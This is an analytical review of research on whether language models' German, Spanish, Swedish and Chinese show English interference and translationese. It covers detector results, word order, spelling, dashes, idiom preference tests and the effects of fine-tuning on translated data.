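When Valentini and colleagues machine-translated Llama's English texts into Spanish, the translations looked less translated to the detector than the Spanish Llama wrote directly. The translations should have looked more translated, as they did in German. Valentini and colleagues found that the translated Llama texts contained unusually few articles. The detector treats a high frequency of *el* ("the") as a sign of translation (weight +0.119), and Llama's texts used *el* less than half as often as Gemini's or people's.

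Spanish with half the normal number of articles is odd, but the detector treats a low number of articles as a sign of original text, so Llama's 34.7% in Spanish may well be too low.

### English as the control

The English detector also labelled some of the models' English as translated. Interference from English can't explain this, so this part of the effect must come from the way the models write in general or from a flaw in the data.

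A model's general writing style could easily produce this result. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that when three models revised or extended people's English essays, they cut pronouns by 40–60% and determiners (words such as "the" and "this") by 25–50%, and raised coordinating conjunctions such as "and" by 13–90%. A translation detector counts these words, but no translation was involved. Llama's missing Spanish articles look like the same habit, though nobody has checked.

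To find out whether the data was at fault, Valentini and colleagues repeated the experiment on a cleaner corpus, Saarland University's *EuroParl-UdS*. It covers debates from 1999 to 2017 in English, German and Spanish, and includes information about each speaker, so researchers can keep only originals by native speakers. The standard version of the parliamentary data has little information about who spoke which language, and that information is sometimes inconsistent. The filter is still imperfect. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues, who used speakers' nationality for the same purpose, note that people can change nationality, that some grew up with a minority language, and that politicians may not have written their own speeches.

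On the filtered corpus, the detector found little or no translationese in the models' English. It labelled their German as translated more often, by a margin that Valentini and colleagues give as 18–26%. These must be percentage points, because a 26% relative increase on a rate near zero would be negligible. Assistant style alone therefore can't explain the clear excess in German.

The size of the effect is much less certain. If the English share was close to zero, the German share on the filtered corpus must have been between 20% and 30%, or slightly higher. That is about half, or less, of the 60.2% that Gemini scored on the main data, so the headline figure overstates what the more careful corpus supports.

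Some of the drop may come from the detector. It was accurate on human text in this corpus, but it missed many German texts that the models had certainly translated.

| Filtered corpus | English | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training samples of each kind | 3,200 | 1,244 | 1,276 |
| Accuracy on human originals and translations | 94.2% | 96.7% | 88.5% |
| Gemini's translations labelled translated | not tested | 76.0% | 89.7% |
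| Llama's translations labelled translated | not tested | 60.6% | 87.8% |

The German detector caught all of those model translations on the main data, but after filtering it misses 39% of Llama's translations. It probably also misses some translationese in Llama's free writing, so the filtered figures may be too low. The main figures, however, may be too high.

### Common words and rare words

The detector multiplies the frequency of each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and a positive total means "translated". In the German detector, *auch* ("also") has the largest weight in absolute value, at −0.327, so frequent use of it counts strongly towards an original. *Äußerst* ("extremely") has a weight of +0.200 and counts towards a translation.

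An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose each frequency runs on a scale from 0, the lowest in the training texts, to 1, the highest. A text with *auch* at 0.7 and *äußerst* at 0.1 gets

−0.327 × 0.7 + 0.200 × 0.1 = −0.209

from these two words. If the same text had *auch* at only 0.3, the sum would be −0.078. The text has moved 0.131 towards the translated side, and it contains nothing a reader could point to. To do the same damage with *äußerst*, a writer would have to raise it from 0.1 to about 0.75, and a German reader would notice that.

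Gemini and Llama produced text much like the second one. They largely avoided *äußerst*, as native writers do, but their use of *auch* was closer to that of translators. Valentini and colleagues found more generally that the models avoid rare words that mark a translation but get the frequency of common words wrong.

They suggest that preference training is responsible, because people who rate answers mark them down for strange words but not for containing too few *auch*. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after preference training, which they did not do. A simpler possible explanation is that a low temperature setting discourages improbable words, which would keep *äußerst* out of the text with or without preference training.

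Much of the German result may rest on words like *auch*, which is far more common in German than its equivalents are in some other languages. The linguist Blumenthal counted 197 uses of *auch* in one issue of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* from January 1984 and 46 uses of *aussi* in an issue of *Le Monde* from the same month. Part of the difference is that *auch* also serves as a particle that affects the tone of a sentence, and French often uses no word for this. A translator working from a text with few equivalents of *auch* has little reason to use it as often as a German writer would.

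This explains why *auch* is a sign of original German, but it doesn't point to English. Borah and colleagues trained a network on German originals and translations from Spanish, with every word replaced by its part of speech. Adverbs, the class that includes *auch*, were the strongest sign of an original. Too few adverbs may therefore be a sign of German translated from almost any language. A model that uses *auch* too rarely sounds translated, but that is only weak evidence of English influence.

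Differences between speech and writing may also affect the detector. Parliamentary originals are speeches that staff transcribe and edit, and translators work from this written record and may make it more formal. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues suggested that this is why simple past forms, which belong to written German, marked the translated paragraphs in their data. Particles like *auch* are typical of speech. If translators cut some of them to tidy the text, the German detector has partly learned to tell speech from polished prose, which is what chat models write.

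The English control partly addresses this objection. English speeches go through the same process, so if the detector mostly measured formality, it should have flagged the models' formal English, but it flagged almost none on the filtered corpus. However, German expresses a spoken tone with small particles that English mostly lacks, so the same degree of formality could have a larger effect on German text. Testing on a corpus of German essays or articles, where originals and translations are both written texts, would remove this doubt.

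### What native speakers noticed

Valentini and colleagues also asked native speakers to judge 60 sentences in German and 60 in Spanish. In German, the annotator marked none of Gemini's sentences as translated, although the detector flagged 60.2% of Gemini's texts. For Llama, the annotator marked 37.5%, close to the detector's 37.6%. In Spanish, the annotator marked 28.6% for both models, while the detector flagged 56.6% for Gemini and 34.7% for Llama.

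The near-perfect match for Llama is almost certainly a coincidence. The sixty sentences cover so many kinds of text that there are only seven or eight of each, so 37.5% is 3 out of 8 and 28.6% is 2 out of 7. One of those 3 was a sentence the annotator thought might be either translated or machine-generated. With samples this small, 3 out of 8 is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 76%, and 2 out of 7 with one from 4% to 71%.

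Gemini's zero is a little more informative, because if the annotator had flagged German sentences at the detector's rate, the chance of finding none in seven or eight would be well below 1%. So the annotator and the detector responded to different things. The detector also had more text to judge, about 2,000 tokens per sample, while the annotator judged single sentences. Kunilovskaya's detector failed on short segments too, and a person can hardly tell from one sentence whether its author uses *auch* too seldom.

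The annotators' reasons fit this. Most cited an unusual word or combination of words, and few mentioned anything like frequency. Tirkkonen-Condit's readers of human translations had also relied on conspicuous words. Valentini and colleagues take the judgements as a sign that the models have learned to avoid mistakes that people can notice. They note that the study was small and that the annotators were their educated acquaintances, not independent recruits. The judgements are consistent with Valentini and colleagues' interpretation, but a sample this small could hardly have contradicted it.

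### Why Greek and Pashto came out lower

Valentini and colleagues found less translationese in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish. They had expected more, because models usually write worse in languages with less training text, and they offer three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that smaller languages have less translated text in the training data. English is often translated into German and Spanish, so the web contains a great deal of translated text in those languages. Greek and Pashto may have less, which would give a model fewer translations to imitate. But the share of translated text matters more than the amount, and Kunz and colleagues estimate that this share is higher in smaller languages, which counts against the explanation.

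Word order might also matter, since Greek and Pashto allow many orders, while German has strict rules about where the verb goes. A model that carries English word order into Greek will often produce an acceptable sentence. But grammatical sentences can still show English influence, as did the subject-first Greek that multilingual BERT favoured, and a detector that counts sequences of parts of speech should pick up this kind of shift over 2,000 tokens. Spanish also counts against this explanation, because its word order is freer than that of English, yet its scores were about as high as those for German.

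The remaining explanation is that German and Spanish are affected because they resemble English. A model may represent similar languages in overlapping ways, which would make English patterns harder to suppress. This fits Toury's point that a feature passes easily into a translation when the target language has a matching form. If the explanation is right, Dutch and Swedish should score high and Korean low, which anyone with suitable texts could test. The sentence pairs of Nakai and colleagues give it no clear support, since the larger Gemma model failed about three times as often in Portuguese as in French, though the two are about equally close to English. The choice of constructions affects those rates, so they don't refute the explanation either.

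Another possible explanation for the Pashto result is that the detector was worse in that language. It was trained on 400 samples of each kind, and it missed 17% of Gemini's translations and 22% of Llama's. Valentini and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Pashto Wikipedia articles used as originals may themselves be translations from English. A detector trained on mislabelled originals would classify some translationese as native. With only 100 test samples of each kind, a share of 30% would also have a margin of error of about nine points either way.

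The Greek result is harder to dismiss in this way. The detector identified all of Gemini's Greek translations and 92.2% of Llama's, so it reliably recognises translated Greek from these models. When the same models wrote Greek freely, they did produce less text that resembled translation. But the filtered corpus, which lowered the German figures, has no Greek, so it can't be used to check this result.

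### Prompts, genre and source language

Prompts can themselves contain translationese. The target-language prompts included opening sentences, which may have been machine-translated. If they were, the models were continuing or imitating translated German, and a model tends to keep to the style of the text it is given. *The Art of Asking* (2025) studied ways of improving translated prompts and found that even small changes substantially affected the fluency of the answers. Guo and colleagues also found that the language of a request affected the Chinese that models produced. Translated openings are unlikely to explain the whole result, because they should have raised the scores in Greek and Pashto as well. They could still explain part of the German and Spanish scores, and repeating the test with openings from speeches by native speakers would show how much.

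The percentages may not apply to ordinary use, because they come from parliamentary debate and most people ask chat models for emails, summaries and explanations. Detectors do worse outside their training genre, so Valentini and colleagues would need originals and translations of emails to train a new detector for a chatbot's emails. The percentages are best read as a comparison between languages and between models within one genre.

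The detector also doesn't identify the source language. It has only one category for translated text, so it can label a German text as translated because the text resembles translations from English or because it resembles translations in general. A much more direct test of English influence would be to train a source-language classifier like Koppel and Ordan's on German translated from English, French, Spanish and Polish, then apply it to German text by Gemini. Texts translated since 2004 would complicate the training, because the Parliament has often translated smaller languages by way of English, French or German, and the records don't show which translations were done this way.

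Both models are now out of date, and a stronger model may use *auch* more like a native writer. This would be fairly easy to test because the detectors were trained only on human text, so they can score any newer model's output without retraining, provided the model writes in the same genre from the same prompts.

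## Word order in German news articles written by models

Valentini and colleagues' detector produces one result for about 2,000 tokens of German, so it can't identify which sentence is faulty. Word order can be checked in individual sentences, because German and English structure main clauses differently.

The conjugated verb comes second in a German main clause. Almost any phrase can stand before it, in a slot that grammarians call the pre-field. If the verb has two parts, such as "has" and "rejected", the second part goes to the end, so the two parts bracket the middle of the sentence.

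| What comes first | Pre-field | Verb, first part | Middle | Verb, second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | *Der Minister* (the minister) | *hat* (has) | *gestern den Plan* (yesterday the plan) | *abgelehnt* (rejected) |
| Adverb | *Gestern* (yesterday) | *hat* (has) | *der Minister den Plan* (the minister the plan) | *abgelehnt* (rejected) |
| Object | *Den Plan* (the plan) | *hat* (has) | *der Minister gestern* (the minister yesterday) | *abgelehnt* (rejected) |

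All three sentences mean that the minister rejected the plan yesterday. The reader knows who rejected what because *der* marks the subject and *den* the object. According to *Information structure and cognitive states in the structure of German sentences*, this case marking is why German can easily move an object to the front, where English needs a special construction such as "It was the plan that the minister rejected".

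English allows an adverb at the front of a sentence, but the subject still comes before the verb, as in "Yesterday the minister rejected the plan." Copied word for word, this order is wrong in German. Researchers look for a subtler effect in fluent models, where the sentences are correct but the word orders appear in proportions that a German writer wouldn't use.

English influence could also appear at the end of the sentence. A German journalist would normally write *Der Minister hat den Plan wegen der Kosten abgelehnt*, literally "the minister has the plan because of the costs rejected". Putting *wegen der Kosten* after *abgelehnt* follows the English order. A German reader would understand it, but it sounds like speech or an afterthought.

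### How often German writers put the object first

Subject-first sentences are normal in German. Bader and Koukoulioti's *When Object-Subject Order is Preferred to Subject-Object Order* reports that the subject comes before the object more often overall, and that speakers find this order more acceptable. The preference reverses under certain conditions, such as when the object picks out something from a set the text has already introduced. After "The minister examined three plans", for example, a German writer can naturally continue *Den ersten hat er abgelehnt*, literally "the first has he rejected".

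Word order also depends on the verb. Some German verbs take a subject and a noun in the dative case, as *gefallen* ("to please") does in *Dem Maler gefällt das Bild*, literally "to the painter pleases the picture". With one group of these verbs, the dative tends to come before the verb. Somers, Leuschner and colleagues (2025) argue in *A corpus-based analysis of the Dat-Nom/Nom-Dat alternation in German* that verbs in this group alternate between putting the dative first and putting the subject first.

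Genre and topic affect how often writers have a reason to start a sentence with something other than the subject, so the comparison text has to match the model's text in both.

### Four models imitating newspapers

*Tracing English interference in AI-generated German* (Valentinelli, 2026) compares four models' imitations of German newspaper articles with a purpose-built corpus of real ones. The comparison covers both the order of subject, verb and object and the kind of phrase in the pre-field (the position before the finite verb).

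The models clearly preferred subject-verb-object order, and their sentence structures were less varied than the journalists'. They also produced constructions that are unusual in German, following English word order where a German writer would use the sentence bracket. Some models came close to the journalists' patterns on some variables, but only to a limited extent and depending on the context.

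Valentinelli's *Tra linguaggio umano e artificiale* (2025), a talk on a preliminary version of the study, lists the models as OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2, all released in 2024. The human-written articles were political journalism from newspapers such as the broadsheet *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the tabloid *BILD*.

In the talk, Valentinelli concluded that English significantly influences the models' German. The 2026 paper more cautiously proposes that the results "may suggest" interference from the English in the training data. The cautious version is easier to defend because the case for English influence rests largely on an imbalance in training text, given in the talk as over 90% English and 1.5% German. Nobody outside the companies can confirm those shares for all four models, and *LLäMmlein* (2024), which introduces a family of models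 trained only on German, notes that Mistral has disclosed little about its German data. Even exact shares would show only that English could have interfered.

The mix of newspapers may also explain some of the difference in variety. Broadsheets and tabloids build sentences differently, so a corpus containing both will vary more than a corpus of either alone. A model that writes every article in one generic newspaper style would vary less than the mixed corpus, whether or not that style came from English.

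### English or a taste for plain sentences

Subject-first order is usual in English and is also the most common order in German. A model will overuse it in German if it carries over English word order, but also if it tends to write the plainest possible sentences in any language.

There is evidence for the second explanation. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) cites Simon and colleagues (2023), who found that machine-written text in both English and Spanish kept very consistently to subject-verb-object order, while human writers varied the order noticeably more. Interference from English could explain the Spanish result but not the English one.

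Models' news writing in English shows a similar loss of variety. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) compared *New York Times* articles with text from six models released before October 2023. Each model received the headline and first three words of a real article and continued from there. The study analysed every sentence with a detailed computer grammar of English and counted how often each construction occurred.

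The models resembled one another closely. Twelve journalists with more than 100 sentences each differed more from one another than from a model. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that a model's text is a kind of average of human grammar. If so, averaging would explain much of what Valentinelli found in German, even without any influence from English.

The English study did not measure word order directly, and its findings on single constructions are weak. For example, the models more often combined a word with the phrase that completes it, such as a verb with its object, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of constructions tested.

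Word order in generated German seems to depend on the model as well as the language. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) measured word order in German and Hindi answers that Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B wrote to questions about supplied passages. Llama used subject-verb-object order more often than Qwen in both languages. More English in Llama's training could explain this, but the two models differ in many other ways, and Chinese, the language Qwen's developers know best, is also mostly subject-verb-object.

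Verb tense and subordinate clauses also distort the German count. The program finds the verb of each clause and records whether the subject and object come before or after it. Such parsers treat the participle as the main verb, so *Der Minister hat den Plan abgelehnt* counts as subject-object-verb. *Der Minister verwarf den Plan*, which also means that the minister rejected the plan, has a one-word verb and counts as subject-verb-object. Subordinate clauses put the whole verb at the end, so they count as subject-object-verb too. A model could therefore raise its subject-verb-object share by using the simple past more or writing fewer subordinate clauses, and still begin its sentences exactly as a German journalist would. Valentinelli's other measure, the content of the pre-field, doesn't have this problem because it depends only on what comes before the finite verb.

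Models trained on a single language give a little more reason to doubt that English is the cause. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) compares how well models learn languages with different basic word orders. With 5 MB of training text, subject-verb-object languages had no advantage over subject-object-verb languages. With 1 GB they had a large advantage, in both single-language and multilingual models. English can't explain the advantage in models trained without it. But the advantage is more closely related to the amount and quality of text available in each language than to word order, and a model that learns French more easily than Hindi won't necessarily prefer French-like sentences when it writes German.

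Valentinelli's finding about the bracket is better evidence of English influence. A model that prefers plain sentences should use the ordinary German construction, with the second part of the verb at the end. That preference can't explain an unusual construction that matches English. The model might instead be avoiding difficulty, since closing the bracket early leaves a writer less to keep track of, and German speakers do the same in conversation. Counting such sentences in German that people translated from English would help test this. If they are common there and rare in the journalists' articles, English becomes the more likely source.

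### The comparison that would decide

The most useful addition would be to compare English newspapers with English articles by the same four models on the same events.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of main clauses in German newspapers begin with something other than the subject, compared with 25% of the model's. If the English shares are 25% for newspapers and 15% for the model, the model uses such openings about two-fifths less often than newspapers in both languages, and a general habit explains the German result. If the model's English matches the newspapers at 25%, the habit is not general, and English influence becomes much more plausible. The prompts must not supply the opening words, as Zamaraeva and colleagues' did, because the first three words in German often determine what fills the pre-field.

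Models might also overuse subject-first order because of a weakness unrelated to English, such as too little German training text. Comparing the LLäMmlein models, which were trained only on German, with existing models that were trained first on English and then further on German would help separate these explanations. If only the models that started in English overuse subject-first order, their early English training is probably the cause, but if both kinds do, it is not. Even German-only training doesn't remove every trace of English, because German web text includes translations.

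*Comparison of Grammar Characteristics of Human-Written Corpora and Machine-Generated Texts* (2025) comes close to the first design. Six models wrote German descriptions of terms from Wikipedia, and one also wrote them in English and French. The study found systematic grammatical differences between human and machine text. But its main measure was how nouns in different cases occur together, which gives little information about their order. Its parser could also analyse only 42.1% of the sentences in its source material.

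The classifier results described earlier give some indirect support for English influence, since the models' German looked more like translated text than their English did. However, the classifier relied heavily on the frequency of words like *auch*.

### Foreign words with two spellings

English influence could also appear in spelling. German spells some foreign words in two ways, one native-looking and one foreign, such as *Kalligrafie* and *Kalligraphie* or *Dekolletee* and *Dekolleté*. Lang, Gierke and Tu, in *Orthographic diversity in Large Language Models*, tested 48 such words at the Leibniz Institute for the German Language. They used as their standard an earlier study of which spellings people use, carried out for the Council for German Orthography.

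They put each spelling into the same sentence and calculated its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the word in that place. If a model gives *Kalligraphie* a probability of 2% and *Kalligrafie* 0.5%, the surprisals (with natural logarithms) are 3.9 and 5.3. The gap of 1.4 means the first spelling is four times as probable. A small gap suggests the model might use either.

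For words with *ee* or *é*, the six models mostly preferred the same spelling as people. For words with *f* or *ph*, people use *f* more often in all but two cases, but the models often favoured *ph*. This could be English influence, since English has *ph* in "calligraphy" and "graphic", but French also has it, as does much older German, which is surely in the training data. English and French influence would also favour *é* over *ee*, but there the models mostly kept to German usage.

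In a small trial, Lang and colleagues had two Llama-based models fill in a blank in a sentence 100 times for each of four words, and write 50 short texts on each of four topics. Neither model varied its spelling of *Kalligrafie* or *Grafik*, although the gap between the spellings of *Kalligrafie* had been very small. The spelling of the other two words did vary, often with incorrect forms such as *Decolleté* and *Frappe*, some of which Lang and colleagues say their English instructions may have caused. They conclude that models could make German spelling more varied, since some models often produce rare forms. Valentinelli found that models make sentence structure less varied, so a model can write monotonous sentences even if its spelling is erratic.

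### Dashes in Austrian online news

Zechner and Yudytska, in *Detection of Large Language Model Usage in Austrian News Media*, used the dash as a sign that a model had written an article. They collected 123,455 articles, nearly all from seven Austrian outlets and published in October of each year from 2021 to 2025. At *Heute*, a free newspaper, about 90% of articles had no dash from 2021 to 2023. That share fell to about 48% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. At the online outlet *Exxpress*, it fell from over half to about a quarter in 2025.

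New publishing software could also cause a rise in dashes by converting typed hyphens, so Zechner and Yudytska counted both. At *OE24*, the rate of dashes rose from about 0.41 to 1.35 between 2024 and 2025 while spaced hyphens stayed near zero, which indicates that the newer text was written with more dashes. At the weekly *Falter*, hyphens almost vanished in 2023 as dashes appeared. Zechner and Yudytska attribute this change to software, but that explains only part of it, because dashes rose about twice as much as hyphens fell.

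The figures are fairly good evidence that some outlets publish machine-written articles, and Zechner and Yudytska also found other changes in style at the same outlets. But the figures are poor evidence of English influence. Zechner and Yudytska describe heavy use of the long dash as typical of English but do not test where the models' habit comes from. They counted the shorter, spaced dash, which is the normal German form, so the models had adapted the punctuation to German but overused it. Their two sample articles by ChatGPT have seven dashes in English and thirteen in German. Two articles prove little, but since the habit is conspicuous in English too, it looks like assistant style rather than English influence.

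## Literal phrasing in Swedish and Chinese translations, and the training examples behind it

A calque is better evidence of English influence than a dash or a subject-first sentence, because it copies an identifiable English phrase. English speakers comfort someone with "poor little thing". The word-for-word Swedish version, *stackars lilla sak*, sounds wrong and could seem rude, because *sak* ("thing") refers only to objects. A Swede would say *din stackare*, roughly "you poor one". The example comes from a Swedish dataset of 600 sentences that Kunz and colleagues collected to test whether language models favour literal or natural phrasing.

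### Six hundred lines of dialogue

The sentences are English lines from OpenSubtitles, a collection of mostly spoken dialogue. Kunz and colleagues translated them with OPUS-MT, an older type of dedicated translation system, and with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. A native Swedish-speaking annotator read random parts of the collection and kept lines where OPUS-MT's version showed signs of translationese. For each, the annotator wrote a more natural translation and added up to three tags describing what had gone wrong.

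Some tags mark serious errors (bad grammar, missing words, wrong words or lost meaning). The two most common tags mark milder problems, a slight shift in meaning and a word that sounds unnatural. The remaining tags mark a likely cause, such as slang, an idiom or a direct copy of the English.

| English line | OPUS-MT's Swedish | What is wrong | Natural Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor little thing | *Stackars lilla sak* | *Sak* can't refer to a person | *Din stackare* |
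| You're a detective | *Du är en detektiv* | Swedish has no article before an occupation | *Du är detektiv* |
| It's got good bones (of a house) | *Den har bra ben* | The idiom makes no sense word for word | *Den har bra stomme* ("good framing") |
| This dope watch | *Den här knarkklockan* ("this drug watch") | Slang taken literally | *Den här fräna klockan* |

A second annotator compared GPT-5's translations with the human ones. GPT-5's was equally acceptable in about 40% of cases and better in 36 cases, or 6%, which leaves the human version ahead in a little over half. GPT-5 also failed in other ways than by copying English. For "I had an old bone to pick with you", OPUS-MT wrote about choosing an old bone, while GPT-5 reached for a real Swedish idiom, related to the English "thorn in the side", that doesn't fit. (Swedes have an unplucked goose with someone.)

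The dataset contains only lines that OPUS-MT had translated badly, many of them full of slang, so none of these rates describes ordinary output. GPT-5 would probably do better on an average page of subtitles.

### Scoring a pair of sentences

To test a model's preference, Kunz and colleagues gave it the literal and the natural version and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. A model computes the probability of each word given the words before it, so the probability of a sentence is the product of these numbers. Longer sentences have more factors and therefore lower products. To correct for this, the researchers took the logarithm of each probability and averaged:

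mean log probability = (1/N) × [log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + … + log p(word N | all earlier words)]

N is the number of words, or strictly of tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. The version with the higher score (closer to zero) counts as the one the model prefers. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the detective line works out like this:

| Sentence | Probability of each word in turn | Product | Mean log probability |
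|---|---|---|---|
| *Du är en detektiv* | 0.05, 0.4, 0.2, 0.01 | 0.00004 | −2.53 |
| *Du är detektiv* | 0.05, 0.4, 0.002 | 0.00004 | −3.38 |

The two sentences are equally probable, but the literal one has a higher average log-probability per word. Its extra word, *en*, is easy to predict, so the low probability of *detektiv* is averaged over four words instead of three. Averaging removes the penalty on long sentences, but it favours sentences padded with predictable words.

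The bonus can be large. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, used the same kind of test on 967 sentence pairs from a popular Swedish book by Alexander Katourgi, which sets translation-influenced phrases beside better ones. The literal versions average 5.09 words and the natural ones 4.41. A version of Meta's Llama 3 8B that AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text chose the natural version in 48.9% of all pairs. It did so in 82.1% of the 134 pairs where both versions had the same length and the annotators agreed that the natural one was clearly better. Keeping only equal-length pairs raised the score by 24 points, while keeping only the pairs the annotators agreed on raised it by 5.5. The unfiltered score therefore gives the false impression that this model can't tell natural Swedish from a literal translation.

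In the subtitle dataset, the human versions are slightly longer on average, so the length bonus should, if anything, help them. But their vocabulary can lower their scores, because a model may give a rarer word a lower probability however good its Swedish is. For "We could make you look clean", both systems used *ren*, the everyday word for "clean", though the better choice is *fläckfri* ("spotless").

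### What the English sentence does

Kunz and colleagues scored the pairs with 16 models of 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model scored the Swedish sentences alone, then after a prompt that contained the English line and a request to translate it, and again with up to ten preceding English lines as context. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model rated the human version above OPUS-MT's.

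| Model | Swedish only | With the English line | With the English line and five before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, chat version (Google) | 58.3% | 48.7% | 57.0% |
| AI Sweden's Llama 8B | 56.7% | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| EuroLLM 9B (a European project) | 49.7% | 41.3% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 47.8% | 40.5% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 47.3% | 35.2% | 35.5% |
| Average of all 16 | 51.2% | 39.3% | 43.3% |

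In the Swedish-only test, seven of the 16 models preferred the human version more often than not, and the other nine preferred it in 46% to 50% of the 600 pairs, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Chance performance is still a poor result on sentences that a native speaker had picked out as unnatural, but it isn't a preference for English patterns. Kunz and colleagues describe a bias towards translationese in all the models, which is too strong for this test.

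When the prompt included the English line, all 16 models preferred OPUS-MT's version in most pairs, and the average fell by 12 points although the Swedish sentences were the same. The effect is clearest where the annotator had tagged the Swedish as a direct translation. In these cases, the best model of each of three families preferred the literal version 37–45% of the time without the English and 54–71% with it, even with ten lines of context. The models could recognize these phrases as poor Swedish to some extent, but not when the prompt included the original. Kunz and colleagues attribute this to the source sentence, but the prompt also added an instruction to translate, which may itself lead the models to favor literal phrasing.

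Context helped most models a little. Adding the five preceding lines recovered about a third of the loss on average, and nearly all of it for the largest Gemma model.

The human versions did even worse against GPT-5's translations, winning 40–47% of the pairs without the English line and 24–36% with it. Larger models tended to favour GPT-5's translations more. This is weak evidence that the models prefer translationese, because the annotators judged GPT-5's version to be as good or better in nearly half the cases.

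### Idioms and translated instructions

Kunz also built a set of 479 Swedish idioms, each paired with a copy in which one word is wrong. Wherever possible, the wrong word came from a similar idiom in English or German, so a model that carries those idioms into Swedish should choose the wrong version. For example, Swedes compare apples and pears (*äpplen och päron*), and the wrong version replaces pears with oranges, as in English. The Swedish idiom for suspecting trouble is to sense owls in the bog (*ana ugglor i mossen*), and the wrong version replaces owls with rats.

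The larger model rarely did. AI Sweden's Llama preferred the right word in 94% of the pairs, and in 92% of those with no counterpart in English or German. Kunz found no sign that it worked out idioms from their English equivalents, and it seems to have memorised them from Swedish text. The model learned idioms late in training, and it was also late to prefer natural over literal phrasing. By contrast, Llama 3 had reached at least 95% of its final accuracy on most of the grammar tests before its extra Scandinavian training began. Even after that training, the model preferred *Jag njuter av att rita* for "I enjoy drawing", which uses the dictionary equivalent of "enjoy", to the more natural *Jag tycker om att rita*.

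Kunz trained two small models of 135 million parameters on the same 25 billion tokens of Swedish web text, one from scratch and one that had already been trained on English. The model trained on English first did better on every test. This is some evidence against the idea that English training in itself makes a model's Swedish sound English, at least for models that are later trained on a lot of Swedish.

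Fine-tuning did make the models worse. Kunz fine-tuned the small models on 456,780 example conversations. A Gemma model, instructed to make the Swedish as natural as possible, had translated them from English. A check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese. AI Sweden had tuned its Llama on examples that GPT-3.5 had translated. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the better sentence, before and after fine-tuning.

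| Test | AI Sweden's Llama 8B | Small model, English first | Small model, Swedish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 94.1 → 88.9 | 81.8 → 68.4 | 63.2 → 48.5 |
| Natural or literal phrasing, equal length | 82.1 → 59.7 | 69.4 → 50.0 | 58.2 → 50.0 |
| Learners' errors in word choice | 90.2 → 87.5 | 85.6 → 80.6 | 77.2 → 72.6 |
| Swapped or missing words | 98.6 → 98.2 | 95.8 → 93.9 | 90.0 → 86.4 |

After tuning, Llama kept its grammar but lost most of its preference for natural phrasing, and the small models ended up no better than guessing. The small models' loss came early in the tuning, so training them for less time would not have prevented it. The sample is small, but Llama's drop from 110 to 80 right answers out of 134 is too large to be due to chance.

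Translated training examples are an obvious possible cause, and Kunz suggests another. Natural phrasing and idioms are more common in speech than in writing, and instruction data is formal and technical in any language, so it may push a model towards stiff phrasing no matter who wrote it. Chat training can also distort the scoring of bare sentences, as it did for one Gemma model in the tests by Nakai and colleagues. That can't be the whole explanation here, because Llama's scores on swapped and missing words hardly changed.

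The experiment lacks a control in which the same model is tuned on instructions written by Swedes. Results from Kunz and colleagues suggest this control would matter. When they ran the equal-length pairs from Katourgi's book, all four Gemma chat versions scored 7 to 12 points below their base models. Google hasn't published Gemma's fine-tuning data, so it's unclear whether translated Swedish is the reason. On the subtitles, the two larger Gemma chat versions did slightly better than their base models. Kunz's experiment therefore shows that this kind of fine-tuning weakens the preference for natural Swedish. Translated text is a likely cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

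### How literal GPT-4's Chinese was

A second line of work attributes literal phrasing to translated training examples, based on their content. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used nine combinations of model and prompt to translate 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. The texts were news, scientific writing, Wikipedia articles and Quora posts. Professional translators then marked every overly literal passage, whether the problem was the flow of a sentence or a single phrase. For example, a model translated "suffer" in "cats suffer night blindness" as *zāoshòu*, a literal equivalent that Chinese writers don't normally use for illness. When asked to polish the sentence, it switched to *huànshàng*, the usual verb for coming down with a disease.

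The Translationese Span Ratio is the share of a document's length that a translator marks as translationese, averaged over three translators. If a translation is 400 characters long and the translators mark 120, 80 and 70 of them, the ratios are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.175, and the average is 0.225. Li and colleagues counted a document as substantially translationese when the average exceeded 0.2, so this one would narrowly qualify.

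| Model and prompt | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 53% |
| ALMA 13B (a specialised translation model) | 36% | 59% |
| GPT-4, plain request | 43% | 50% |
| GPT-4, asked for a fluent, typical style | 35% | 53% |
| GPT-4, asked to polish its own translation | 25% | 42% |

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, so the percentages are out of date. They also depend heavily on the threshold of 0.20, because GPT-4's average ratio for translations into Chinese was 0.20.

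GPT-4 produced overly literal English when translating from German at least as often as it produced overly literal Chinese when translating from English. English is GPT-4's strongest language, so English dominance can't be the only cause of literal phrasing. Some of it must come from the process of translating.

Asking for a natural style had no consistent effect, but asking GPT-4 to improve its own draft cut the Chinese figure from 43% to 25%. Both prompts made the same demands on style and differed only in whether they asked the model to translate or to polish. Li and colleagues conclude that the model can produce natural Chinese but doesn't do so when asked to translate.

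### The examples, and what polishing them achieved

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to translate from pairs of source texts and example translations. The pairs usually come from standard test sets for machine translation. Li and colleagues sampled 500 pairs from the data used to train ALMA and gave them to the same translators. In 40.4% of the Chinese translations and 34.2% of the English ones, the translators judged over a fifth of the text too literal. A model trained on such pairs learns to stay close to the source text.

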